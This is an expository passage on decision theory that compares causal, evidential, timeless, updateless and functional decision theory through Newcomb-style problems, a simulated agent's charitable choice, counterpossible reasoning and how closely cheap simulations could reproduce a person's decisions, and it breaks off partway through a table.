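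*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post by a mathematics student, works through the case where the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. It also assumes even odds on whatever the agent cannot influence, which is the original's choice if she is the simulation and the contents of the box if she is the original. Taking one box then has an expected value of $750,250, and taking two boxes has an expected value of $250,750. The calculation does not depend on the two agents choosing alike, because a simulated agent who takes one box enriches the original even if the original chooses differently.

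Nozick had argued for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see inside them and would want the agent to take everything. Neal replied that if the agent is in the simulation, the friend may not exist. If he exists and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box.

The advice is stable only if *q* does not depend on which way the agent is leaning. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes a case where the corresponding probability does. The predictor may have already decided whether to fill the box, or may be waiting to see what the agent takes. A second, very reliable forecaster has told her that the predictor is waiting if she will take both boxes, and has already acted if she will take one. If she expects to take both, she should think her choice affects the box, which is a reason to take one. If she expects to take one, she should think it has no effect, which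 is a reason to take both. An agent facing a simulating predictor avoids this loop as long as the original and the simulation lean the same way, because her leaning then gives her no evidence about which of them she is.

### Errors in the simulation

Now suppose that in a fraction *e* of runs, chance replaces the simulation's output. In those runs the simulated agent's choice makes no difference, so the expected gain from taking one box shrinks by the factor (1 − e):

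q × (1 − e) × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

At even odds, CDT still recommends one box unless chance decides more than 99.9% of runs. If *q* is only 1%, the limit is about 90%. With random errors of this kind, this way of reasoning does not change abruptly once the predictor is imperfect, though a forum commenter complained in *Why is it a 50⁄50 chance?* that it does.

At even odds, CDT's condition for one-boxing is also the same as EDT's. If the simulation is otherwise exact and a fair coin supplies the random outputs, the dependence gap is 1 − e, and EDT recommends one box when this exceeds 0.001. EDT's reason is that one-boxing is evidence of a full box, even though the agent may have no influence over the contents, while CDT's reason is the chance that her choice determines them.

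Neal pointed out that the source of the errors matters. If a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly after an accurate simulation, the mistakes are unrelated to what the agent is thinking, so she has no reason to believe that she in particular can beat the game. But the simulation itself might go wrong whenever a participant thinks of one particular argument, perhaps because it leaves out an obscure memory on which the argument depends. Anyone who knows this and finds herself thinking of that argument can conclude that she is the original, and under CDT she should then take both boxes.

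Crude predictors cause a bigger problem, because they may not simulate anyone. Aaronson argued that predicting this choice is as hard as predicting everything else about a person, since she might base it on anything, such as whether the number of letters in some words from a childhood memory is odd. A reader objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Aaronson's argument is persuasive for a predictor who is never wrong about anyone. But most people don't choose by counting letters, and a questionnaire might predict them with 51% accuracy. An agent who knows the predictor used a questionnaire has no reason to think she is the simulation. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, although EDT may still recommend taking one.

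### Copies that care only about themselves

The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent wants the original to be rich. Neal made this explicit, supposing that she has "sympathy" for the real person or that both had always meant to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument might fail here. A simulated agent may disappear as soon as she has chosen. If she cares only about what happens to her, she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind for someone else's benefit. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if she is the original and loses her nothing if she is simulated, so a selfish agent who follows CDT takes both whatever *q* is.

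The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes this point against defenders of FDT who appeal to the possibility that the agent is the simulation. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent is self-interested, and a self-interested agent who is simulated cares about her simulated self.

The objection holds if the agent is completely selfish, but fails if she cares even a little about the original. Suppose that the agent, if simulated, values each dollar the original receives at a fraction *w* of a dollar of her own. She should take one box when q × w × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000. At even odds, *w* need only be above 0.001. Someone who plans to give her winnings to famine relief may pass this test easily, since the hungry benefit equally whether she or her copy secured the money.

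Dr. Evil's case requires the opposite assumption, because the threat works only if Dup cares more about avoiding pain than about Dr. Evil's plans for the Earth. When a reader asked what the simulated agent would find in her box, Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, conceded that one cannot accept both solutions without finding an essential difference between the problems. He suggested that there is one. The Force says what will happen to Dup, but Newcomb's problem specifies only the original's winnings, so it might make sense to focus on those winnings in Newcomb's problem.

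The lecture accidentally changed Elga's case so that the duplicate would die when the real Dr. Evil attacked. Another reader noticed that this removes the reason to surrender. If Dr. Evil is the duplicate, pressing the button does nothing. If he is the original, it kills only a duplicate he does not care about. Surrendering therefore can't have the higher expected value, however likely he is to be the duplicate. Aaronson replied that perfect copies necessarily choose alike, so if Dr. Evil is the duplicate and attacks, the original also attacks and the duplicate dies. That may be a good reason not to press the button, but it depends on the correlation between their choices, which CDT ignores.

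### Copies that can tell they are copies

An agent who could tell whether she was in the simulation could do better by taking one box if simulated and both if real. The predictor would put the million in after seeing the simulated agent take one box, and the original would leave with $1,001,000. CDT recommends this plan to anyone who knows which agent she is and cares about the original's winnings, because *q* is 1 for the copy and 0 for the original.

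The plan requires a clue that only the copy or only the original has. The two agents then have different inputs and make different choices, so the predictor is wrong about everyone who uses the clue. A predictor with an excellent record has presumably left no usable clues. Small differences between the agents may not count as clues. If the simulated agent remembers eggs for breakfast and the original remembers toast, the memory helps only an agent who knows which of them had the eggs. A near-copy can therefore leave an agent as unsure who she is as an exact copy would, although Elga's principle no longer requires exactly even odds.

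Bentham's Bulldog claims to have evidence that he is not simulated, which no predictor can remove. We can stipulate that the simulated algorithm is not conscious, and since he knows that he is conscious, he knows that he is not the algorithm. The usual reply is that consciousness either affects what the agent does or it doesn't. If it does, the algorithm is a bad model of him and predicts his choice badly. If it doesn't, the algorithm goes through the same steps that lead him to announce that he is conscious and take both boxes, so the predictor sees this result and leaves the opaque box empty.

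The reply shows that he cannot profit from his knowledge, but he may still have it. Some theories of evidence support him. Weatherson notes that, on Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence depends on what she knows, so someone who knows that she has hands has evidence that she is not a handless brain with the same experiences. The brain would reason in the same way and be mistaken. If this is right, the person at the boxes can be certain that she is the original, even though an unconscious program has already gone through all her reasoning. Her *q* is then zero, so under CDT she should take both boxes, and she finds $1,000. To justify taking one box even in this case, a theory needs a link between her choice and the program's output that holds even when she has no doubt about who she is.

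## Choosing the output of a shared computation, 2006 to 2020

A few writers, most of them outside philosophy departments, thought they could supply that link without a new kind of causation. An agent can know exactly which body she is in and still regard her decision as the output of a procedure that also runs elsewhere. On this view, her decision settles the output everywhere the procedure runs.

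In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares count the computer scientist Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among the forerunners of their theory. They take from it a harder version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing the money there, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees two full boxes can learn nothing more about their contents from her choice, so EDT joins CDT in recommending that she take both. But if the predictor is good, agents who would take both hardly ever see two full boxes. Anyone who thinks she should leave the $1,000 needs a reason other than what her choice causes or what it reveals about the boxes.

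### Two calculators and one answer

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, looked for such a reason in arithmetic. In his example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. A gambler has inspected both machines completely but has not worked out the answer. A trustworthy source has told her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks the two equally likely. She should still refuse to pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if the Mongolia calculator shows the first number and the Neptune calculator shows the second, because both will show the same number.

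Causal graphs, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are the usual way to represent such situations, but this one fits them awkwardly. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Two events with a common cause become independent once all their causes are known. The gambler knows the full physical state of both calculators, so the graph implies that she should learn nothing about one screen from seeing the other. The ticket would then have a one in four chance of winning and would be a bargain.

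Yudkowsky's solution was to add a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the gambler's ignorance of a logical fact, and this ignorance obeys the same rules of inference as ignorance of a common cause. Yudkowsky did not claim that the number physically causes what the screens display.

An agent who is still deciding is in a similar position, because she may know a lot about her own brain without having worked out what it will conclude. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky had outlined in 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore gives her decision a node of the same kind. Under TDT, she should choose as though she controlled the output of the computation she implements, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". If Mara's simulated brain instantiates this computation, so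 does her original's brain.

### Dai's updateless theory

Yudkowsky wrote the outline in answer to Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Dai had given up waiting for TDT to appear and had posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. He then asked what follows if S returns Y rather than something else.

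Any program that gives input X to S, or to a different routine that always returns the same output as S, will receive Y. Dai also allowed for looser relations, such as a routine that agrees with S on only some inputs. The physical universe can count as one more program, with S running inside it, perhaps in several places. The agent considers each possible Y, estimates how the programs she cares about would run if S returned it, and picks the output whose results she prefers. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would make these estimates and left open how it would work.

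The theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent never revises the probabilities of those programs based on what she has seen. In Dai's first example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. Under CDT and EDT she keeps her $100, since she can no longer win anything. Under UDT she still gives both results of the toss equal weight, so paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing.

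This means someone like Mara doesn't need to estimate how likely she is to be the copy. The program that describes her universe calls her procedure twice with the same input, once in the base universe and once inside the simulators' computers. She compares how the whole program runs under each possible output of her procedure.

### Why the agent chooses a policy

In Dai's original version, the agent chose an output only for the input she had received. Dai soon found a case where this fails. An agent learns that she has just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that she is number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

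Number 1 asks what follows if her procedure returns A on input "1". It may then also return A on input "2". By symmetry, returning B on one input would mean returning B on the other, so both options look worthless. Alternatively, returning A on "1" may mean returning B on "2". Both options then look equally good, so she may as well pick A. But number 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

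Dai's remedy was for the agent to set aside her actual input and first choose a policy, a rule that gives an act for every input.

| Policy | Number 1 chooses | Number 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, and both copies break the tie the same way because they run the same program. Each copy looks up what the chosen policy prescribes for her own number only after the tie is broken, so each gets $10.

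These agents are not exact copies, because their inputs differ. Choosing a policy lets them use that difference. Dai noted that this remedy is straightforward only when the agents already share source code and preferences. A single policy can still cover Mara and her original if Mara had eggs for breakfast and her original had toast. It can't if the simulators altered how Mara reasons, unless someone can explain how her way of reasoning is related to the original's.

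### Functional decision theory step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares developed these ideas into functional decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017, published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020) sums up the theory in a slogan: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

Like EDT and CDT, FDT recommends the act with the highest expected value, but it interprets "if she does this act" differently. The same notation covers all three theories. Let V be the value of the outcome, E an expected value, P the agent's probabilities and x what she has observed. Under EDT, she chooses the act *a* with the highest

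E[V | ACT = a, OBS = x]

Under CDT, she also needs a causal graph G. She uses Pearl's "do" operation, which sets one node to a chosen value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates only what lies downstream. She chooses the *a* with the highest

E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

FDT applies the same operation to a different node:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

"Argmax over a" means the act that maximizes the quantity after it. The second "FDT(P, G, x)" names a node in the agent's own model, which stands for whatever her decision function returns given P, G and x. The graph must now show logical connections as well as causal ones.

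To use the formula, the agent finds the node for the output of her function on her present inputs. She sets it to the first available act and follows every arrow leading out of it, updating whatever she reaches, such as her own movements, a predictor's forecast and the choices of her copies. She leaves everything else unchanged and calculates the expected value. She repeats this for each of the other acts and performs the one with the highest expected value.

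The agent can use this formula without circularity, even though the function appears in its own definition. She needs only a node that refers to her output, and she doesn't have to know its value in advance. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard theorem about computation, shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

FDT also differs from CDT in how an agent uses observations. Under CDT she
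 revises her probabilities, whereas under FDT she uses what she sees to find the right node. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, even when the agent can see the million. The relevant node is what her function returns *on seeing two full boxes*. A predictor that is 99% accurate has very probably filled the second box if the function returns "take one", and left it empty if the function returns "take both". Assuming she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty, she gets $990,010 on average if her function returns "take one" and $11,000 if it returns "take both".

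*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) comments on similar reasoning in a blackmail case. The agent acts as if she could not tell whether she is observing the real threat or exists only in the blackmailer's prediction. Neal gives a similar reason for taking one box, but under FDT the agent would act the same way even if she were certain of being real.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, as Dai's theory does. They present the simpler formula because they think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Dai's problem with numbered copies is one of these.

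### Mara under the three theories

Now suppose that Mara knows she is an exact copy, and that her original's gift is again worth $1,000,000 to her. Under FDT, her graph has a node for her function's output given the famine letter. One arrow leads from this node to her choice and another to the original's. Her choice determines whether she still has $1,000, and the original's determines whether anyone in the base universe gets fed. No arrow connects the two choices. Let *p* be the probability that Mara assigns to the original's giving before she takes her own choice into account.

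| | What Mara does in her model | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | sets her own act, leaves the original's alone | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| EDT | conditions on her act as a piece of news | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | sets the function's output, which changes both acts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

FDT therefore agrees with EDT that she should give the money away.

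A causalist will object that Mara would be $1,000 better off keeping the money, whatever the original does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes her act while holding fixed the function that produces it. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. They add that each decision theory defines dominance by its own way of imagining alternatives, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories. This is a fair reply to the claim that dominance refutes FDT, but it gives a causalist no reason to adopt FDT's way of imagining alternatives.

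EDT and FDT reach the same figures here, but they differ in another case. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it is true and sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter arrives. Under EDT she pays, because her paying would prove that the house has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help her, since she pays even if she understands her own motives perfectly. Under FDT she refuses, because her function's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites.

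In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post, Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the FDT paper for a journal, imagines someone deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the father would probably have had none, and the son would not exist. Since the son values his existence, FDT recommends that he have children, and followers of FDT end up with much worse lives than followers of CDT. A defender might reply that father and son would never really have the same inputs, but this reply also threatens the link between people and their inexact copies.

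*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two ways in which FDT changes CDT. In the paper's table, "updateless" means that the agent chooses a policy without first conditioning on what she has observed.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
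| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Choosing a policy is enough to make a causalist take one box, because a predictor's forecast can depend causally on her policy, but it doesn't make her cooperate with a twin, whose policy she can't physically affect. Mara stands in the same relation to her original as the causalist does to her twin, so her reason to give under FDT comes entirely from the claim that one function's output appears in both places.

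### Imperfect models

Yudkowsky and Soares again use calculators to explain cases where the match is imperfect. Someone who sees one calculator show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 can be fairly sure that another will show the same number, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck the circuits. Similarly, they write, if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, or the agent is partly random, the interdependence between them is "weakened, but not eliminated".

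The analogy works well for one kind of imperfect simulation, which runs the original's exact procedure on unreliable hardware. A cosmic ray can change what a calculator displays, but the calculator was still adding the same two numbers. Yudkowsky treated errors this way in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. If two calculators show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third shows 56,086, each screen is a noisy report of one ideal answer.

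The formula can use an error rate once somebody supplies one. In their model of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares include a node for whether the prediction is accurate and set the probability that it is at 99%. Setting the function's output to "one box" then makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full. Soares and Levinstein discuss a related complication, in which a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion. With probability *y*, her hard-wired tendencies determine whether she shoots, regardless of what FDT recommends. The recommendation makes a difference only in the remaining cases, so the expected benefit of getting it right is multiplied by 1 − *y*.

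The same method works for Mara. Suppose that with probability *y*, some quirk the simulators left out determines what the original does with the letter, and that otherwise the original follows the function Mara runs. Setting the output to "give" instead of "keep" then raises the probability that the original gives by 1 − *y*. This increase has to exceed only 0.001 for giving to be the better choice, as with the dependence gap under EDT.

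But the formalism doesn't specify *y*. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function. A slightly different function is, strictly speaking, another function with its own node, and the definition includes no measure of how similar two functions are. The agent has to know whether an arrow connects the nodes, and how much difference it makes, before she can apply the formula.

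She could not tell this from how often two agents agree. Two people may match 90% of the time because both follow the same procedure with occasional slips, or because they follow unrelated procedures that both usually favour generosity. Changing a procedure's output changes what both people do in the first case, but may affect only one of them in the second.

The theory's supporters admitted the gap but still judged particular cases. Soares and Fallenstein thought it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to match the agent 90% of the time. With their payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The arithmetic is right if the 90% holds whichever act the agent chooses. Under EDT, the 90% only has to be a conditional probability, but under FDT it has to reflect what depends on the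 agent's function. Soares and Levinstein wrote that the outputs of an agent and a decent approximation of her should "still counterfactually covary", and conceded that no full theory of similarity between algorithms existed. Later writers disputed whether FDT's advice holds for near-copies at all, and whether "the same algorithm" has a definite meaning.

### Supposing the impossible

Even for exact copies, FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Logic determines what a function returns on a given input, so if Mara's function returns "give" when she reads the letter, it returns "give" on that input in every possible world. To compare her options, she must still ask what would be true if it returned "keep". Such a question is a *counterpossible*, and Yudkowsky and Soares named the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT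 relative to CDT.

Schwarz explains that this is serious because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods in order to refute them, such as that there is a largest prime, and in these proofs they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If Mara reasoned this way about the output her function does not return, she could prove that the original gives, that the original keeps her money, and that the envelope contains a round square.

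Although she might block some of these inferences, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition, and basic arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Her degrees of belief then violate the rules of probability, under which whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Yudkowsky and Soares need those rules, because they claim that a standard theorem justifying expected utility carries over to FDT. Schwarz also asks whether her function would still give its usual output in other problems if it gave a different output in this one. If it would not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in an unrelated problem.

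Yudkowsky and Soares had replied to the general worry before Schwarz wrote. They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture, then unresolved, is false, even though either the claim or its negation is presumably contradictory. FDT also requires answers only to narrow counterpossible questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output, and people seem to handle those fairly well.

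This reply is persuasive while the agent is undecided, like the gambler waiting for the calculators to finish, but less so once she knows what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent is almost sure that she will take one box, yet to evaluate the alternative she has to ask what *would* be in the box if her function returned "take both". They compare this to saying that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. People can make some sense of that remark, but being unsure whether a theorem is true doesn't help them work out what would follow if a theorem they know to be true were false.

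They also argue that CDT has the same problem, because in a deterministic world a follower of CDT can perform only one act and she too has to imagine performing others. The parallel is incomplete, though, because it is contradictory for a fixed function to give a different answer, while a different movement of Mara's hand might break a law of physics but is logically possible.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defends FDT on this point despite favouring CDT. "My decision function" can mean the particular function I actually run, or whichever function I run. On the second reading, my decision function could easily have returned something else, because I could have run a different function. Few people know exactly which function they run, so Kocurek thinks the second reading is the relevant one for most people. An agent has to suppose the impossible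 only if she is certain which function she runs, as an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act.

This helps more with Newcomb's problem than with Mara. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had run a different function, a predictor who studied her beforehand would probably have noticed, and the prediction would have differed for ordinary causal reasons. But Mara's function is copied from her original's. If Mara had run a different one, perhaps the simulators would have made a copying error, and the original's action would have been the same. To conclude that the original would have acted differently too, Mara must either suppose that the function they share had a different output, which is impossible, or stipulate that the original would have run whatever function she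 ran. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a variant of FDT for a similar reason. An agent who asks "What if I used a different function?" must still imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function behaves as if that function had changed.

For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek proposes treating a counterpossible as a shift in the meaning of words. Someone who supposes that a contradiction is true is trying out another interpretation of terms such as "not". A theorist can then describe that person's state of mind in ordinary logical language and assign the person probabilities that obey all the usual rules. This would answer Schwarz's worry about incoherence, but it does not settle what to hold fixed. A vast number of reinterpretations would make "my function returns 'keep'" true, and Kocurek leaves it to context to determine which are reasonable.

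### Where the graph comes from

Even if someone solved the logical puzzle, Mara would still have to know which arrows to draw. MacDermott and colleagues compared what an agent must find out under each theory. Under EDT, she only has to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they choose and how they fare. Under CDT, she could in principle run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents. Under FDT, she would need to know what happens when a function has a different output, and no experimenter can randomly assign outputs to a function. They concluded in 2023 that FDT has "an epistemic problem" because nobody could yet explain, even in principle, how its followers would learn what they need to know. They thought a solution would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

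The problem arises even for two machines with identical source code. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of this case. In one, changing a policy means changing one machine's compiled code, so only that machine behaves differently. In the other, it means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so both machines do. A causalist and a follower of FDT could therefore agree on every physical detail of Mara's simulation and still draw different graphs.

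Earlier attempts to formalise the missing part had not succeeded. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search. In their longer paper, they acknowledge that no fully satisfactory version exists.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. The agent chooses a policy without first conditioning on her observations, as in UDT, but she compares policies by ordinary conditional probability and needs no theory of logical causation. In their three test problems, she does what FDT recommends. Mara would still give her $1,000 away. She would only have to estimate a dependence gap between policies, and because this gap can be large or small, a near-copy poses no special difficulty in principle. But a follower of this theory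 no longer has grounds for saying that she controls what the original does. She gives because her policy is evidence about the original, and this is the only connection between them that a defender of CDT accepts.

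## How closely a low-cost simulation would reproduce a person's choices, 2003 to 2016

The strength of Mara's evidence depends on how closely the simulators copied her original, and they may have been trying to save resources. A contributor to Felicifia, an online forum about utilitarian ethics, raised this problem in the early 2010s. (The forum's thread numbering suggests that the post came after Brian Tomasik's *Felicifia backups* (2012) and before October 2014, when the forum stopped accepting new users, according to *Timeline of Felicifia*.) The contributor had pictured any simulation we might live in as a full replay of the base universe's history, but had come to think that such a replay would take too many resources.

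People make observations at the quantum level, so a simulation that got all of them right would have to compute physics at that level. But simulating matter this way probably takes many times as much matter in computer hardware. Unless the base universe is much bigger than ours, or makes computation much easier, the simulators will have to invent most of the detail. Books and video recordings would give them a rough picture of the past. The result would resemble a film about the fall of Julius Caesar, in which the costumes and main events may be about right but the filmmakers have made up everything that nobody recorded.

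The post connected this to timeless decision theory. If we are simulated, our choices can still matter a great deal in the base universe, provided they correspond to the choices the same brains made there. A loose re-enactment weakens this correspondence, though the contributor did not know by how much. The correspondence might still be strong enough to matter if, for example, narcissistic people in the future ran huge numbers of approximate copies of their former selves. The post concluded that simulated people probably have somewhat less influence on the base universe than the contributor had thought, and that the case for acting as though we are not simulated is therefore slightly stronger.

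### A convincing world and a matching choice

Bostrom's 2003 standard is that the inhabitants notice nothing odd, which gives the simulators almost no reason to get Mara's choice right. When she opens the famine letter, the paper has to feel like paper and her memories have to be consistent. She can then write a cheque or throw the letter away, and neither choice would seem odd to her or anyone else. Bostrom's simulators can repair a scene that goes wrong, but a wrong choice of this kind would never prompt them to do so.

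The stricter standard is easier to meet in one respect, because it can apply to a single moment. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, defined a copy as a physical structure whose high-level decision-making exactly mirrors one's own. It needs the same current sensory inputs and the same behaviour, possibly only for a short time, but it need not share one's whole environment. Mara could therefore be a copy of her original for the ten minutes she spends on the letter, even if the simulators got that morning's weather wrong and will get her old age wrong.

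Those ten minutes still depend on earlier events. If Mara's sister once persuaded her that charities waste money, the simulation needs a sister who would have said so. Tomasik thought it might be hard to fake conversations with people without simulating them, so friends and family probably need full minds. Their own acquaintances would also be more believable with full minds, and it might be easiest to simulate everyone at once.

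Limits on computing power, however, favor less detailed simulations. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the less computation a type of large-scale social simulation requires, the more likely someone is to run it, though the economic rewards of a simulation need not depend on how much computation it uses. Tomasik similarly expected a person to have more copies in low-resolution simulations, because the same computers can run more of them. But a simulation can be so crude that its inhabitants no longer behave as their originals would, and Tomasik accepted that such inhabitants would not count as copies.

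### Five ways to get a choice wrong

The simulators may give Mara the wrong inputs. For example, her original may have just received an unexpected tax bill that the simulation leaves out because no record of it survives. Such a difference matters only if it affects the decision. A missing tax bill could easily change what someone does with $1,000, but eating eggs instead of toast probably wouldn't. Simulators who can scan a living brain start with most of the relevant memories. If the original died centuries before anyone built the computers, the simulators have to guess her memories from whatever she left behind.

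Low-cost simulations may also get the process behind a person's choices wrong. A model that leaves out the inner workings of synapses needs less computing power, and Bostrom thought the brain probably has a lot of redundancy at that scale to compensate for its noisy and unreliable parts. He was estimating how much computing power a simulated brain would need, but redundancy would also help a simplified model reproduce a person's choices. If real neurons can misfire without changing what a person does, a model can presumably misrepresent some of them without changing it either.

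However, the redundancy has to protect the particular choice being simulated. Noise that leaves a person able to walk, talk and recognise her sister may still change her choice between two almost equally attractive options. Suppose the simplified model makes everyone overvalue their own money by the equivalent of $50 on a $1,000 gift. Mara will then choose as her original did unless the original preferred giving by less than $50. A fixed distortion of this size changes only close decisions, and always towards keeping the money.

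Quantum physics might cause a more serious mismatch. Tomasik allowed that a human brain's behaviour might depend crucially on quantum effects that require too much computation to simulate, which could make it too hard to simulate anyone well enough for their choices to match a biological person's. The simulators could avoid this problem by connecting real brains to a virtual world, although a brain whose body never moved would not undergo the changes that exercise causes. They could even populate a whole planet with real people and fake the signals from space, but Tomasik doubted that many civilisations would waste a planet on one simulation.

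Tomasik suspected that even a simulation that failed in this way could be *subjectively* indistinguishable from a biological person, because an ordinary computer seems able to run the processes we use to reflect on ourselves. Such a copy would be as unsure of her identity as Dr. Evil, but her choices would be poor evidence of what anyone else would choose.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff hold a stronger view, that consciousness arises from physics that no computer can reproduce, acting on structures inside neurons. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, rejects this view and adds that, even if true, it would not rule out simulation, since the larger universe might have uncomputable physics too. That reply works for the question of whether we could be simulated, but it helps Mara less, because simulators with the right kind of physics might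 still choose a kind of brain that takes fewer resources to run.

Random noise would remain even if the inputs and the process were right. In answer to the objection that many duplicates of a brain matter little more than one, Tomasik pointed out that simulations run by different civilisations would hardly agree on every neuron. If a brain is fairly robust to whether one neuron fires, several slightly different simulations can produce the same behaviour, and all of them contain copies of the person "for decision-theoretic purposes". This is plausible for a single neuron, but thousands of small differences may add up. Without a record of a truly random event, simulators can at best reproduce its probabilities, not its outcome in the base universe.

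Errors also build up over time. Tomasik mentioned this as a reason for simulators to prefer short runs, because a long one might diverge further and further from reality. Suppose that Mara has a 99% chance of matching her original on any one choice, and that the choices are independent of each other. The chance that they match on 100 choices in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance of at least one difference. Over 1,000 choices, the chance of a perfect match is about one in 23,000. Real choices are not independent. A different answer to a job offer changes the inputs to thousands of later decisions, while habits and surroundings may bring two lives back together after a trivial difference. Over generations the divergence is probably hopeless, because who gets conceived depends on tiny accidents of timing. If simulators started with the world of 1950 and let it run, most people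 born there a few decades later would have no originals.

The simulation only has to reproduce Mara's response to the letter, not her whole life. If it began that morning from an accurate brain scan, it has had little time to diverge from her actual life, but if it began in her childhood, the simulated Mara might have a different career and might never receive the letter.

Finally, the simulators may interfere. The Felicifia post raises the possibility that a simulation might stay close to the historical record only because somebody keeps revising it. If the simulators do this by overwriting Mara's decision with the original's, the two decisions match perfectly, but her own reasoning didn't produce the match. Under EDT, her act would still be excellent evidence of the original's. Under FDT, this kind of match would carry no weight, since the simulators have to overwrite a decision only when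 her procedure has returned something different.

The simulators might instead rewind and run the evening again until Mara does what the record says. If chance differences between runs give each one a 75% probability of matching, they will get on average three matches and one mismatch in every four runs. They keep only the runs that match, but there is a Mara at her desk in all four. The post made a related point about Bostrom's proposal to rewind when someone notices an anomaly, which is that the experience has already happened even if nobody remembers it. Since Mara can't tell whether the simulators will keep the run she is in, she should put her chance of matching the original at 75%, the same as if they never rewound.

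### Whether copies agree on the big decisions

In an online debate about whether future people will recreate the past in simulations, one participant argued that small differences between copies of a person do not matter. Different versions might choose different words, but they would "agree on major life decisions" because the simulators would design them to. An opponent asked how there could be several versions of a person if they all decided alike. The participant replied that the argument only required the versions to agree on a few key decisions, such as whether to support building simulations.

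A simple model helps in judging this claim. Suppose that Mara and her original both prefer giving to keeping by some amount *d*. When each of them decides, random noise shifts how large that difference seems to her. The noise is independent in the two women and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*, and each gives if the difference still seems to be in favour of giving. The probability that she does is

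p = Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a certain point. The match rate is the probability that both give plus the probability that both keep:

match rate = p² + (1 − p)²

| Strength of the preference | Each chooses the option she prefers | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| d = s | 84% | 73% |
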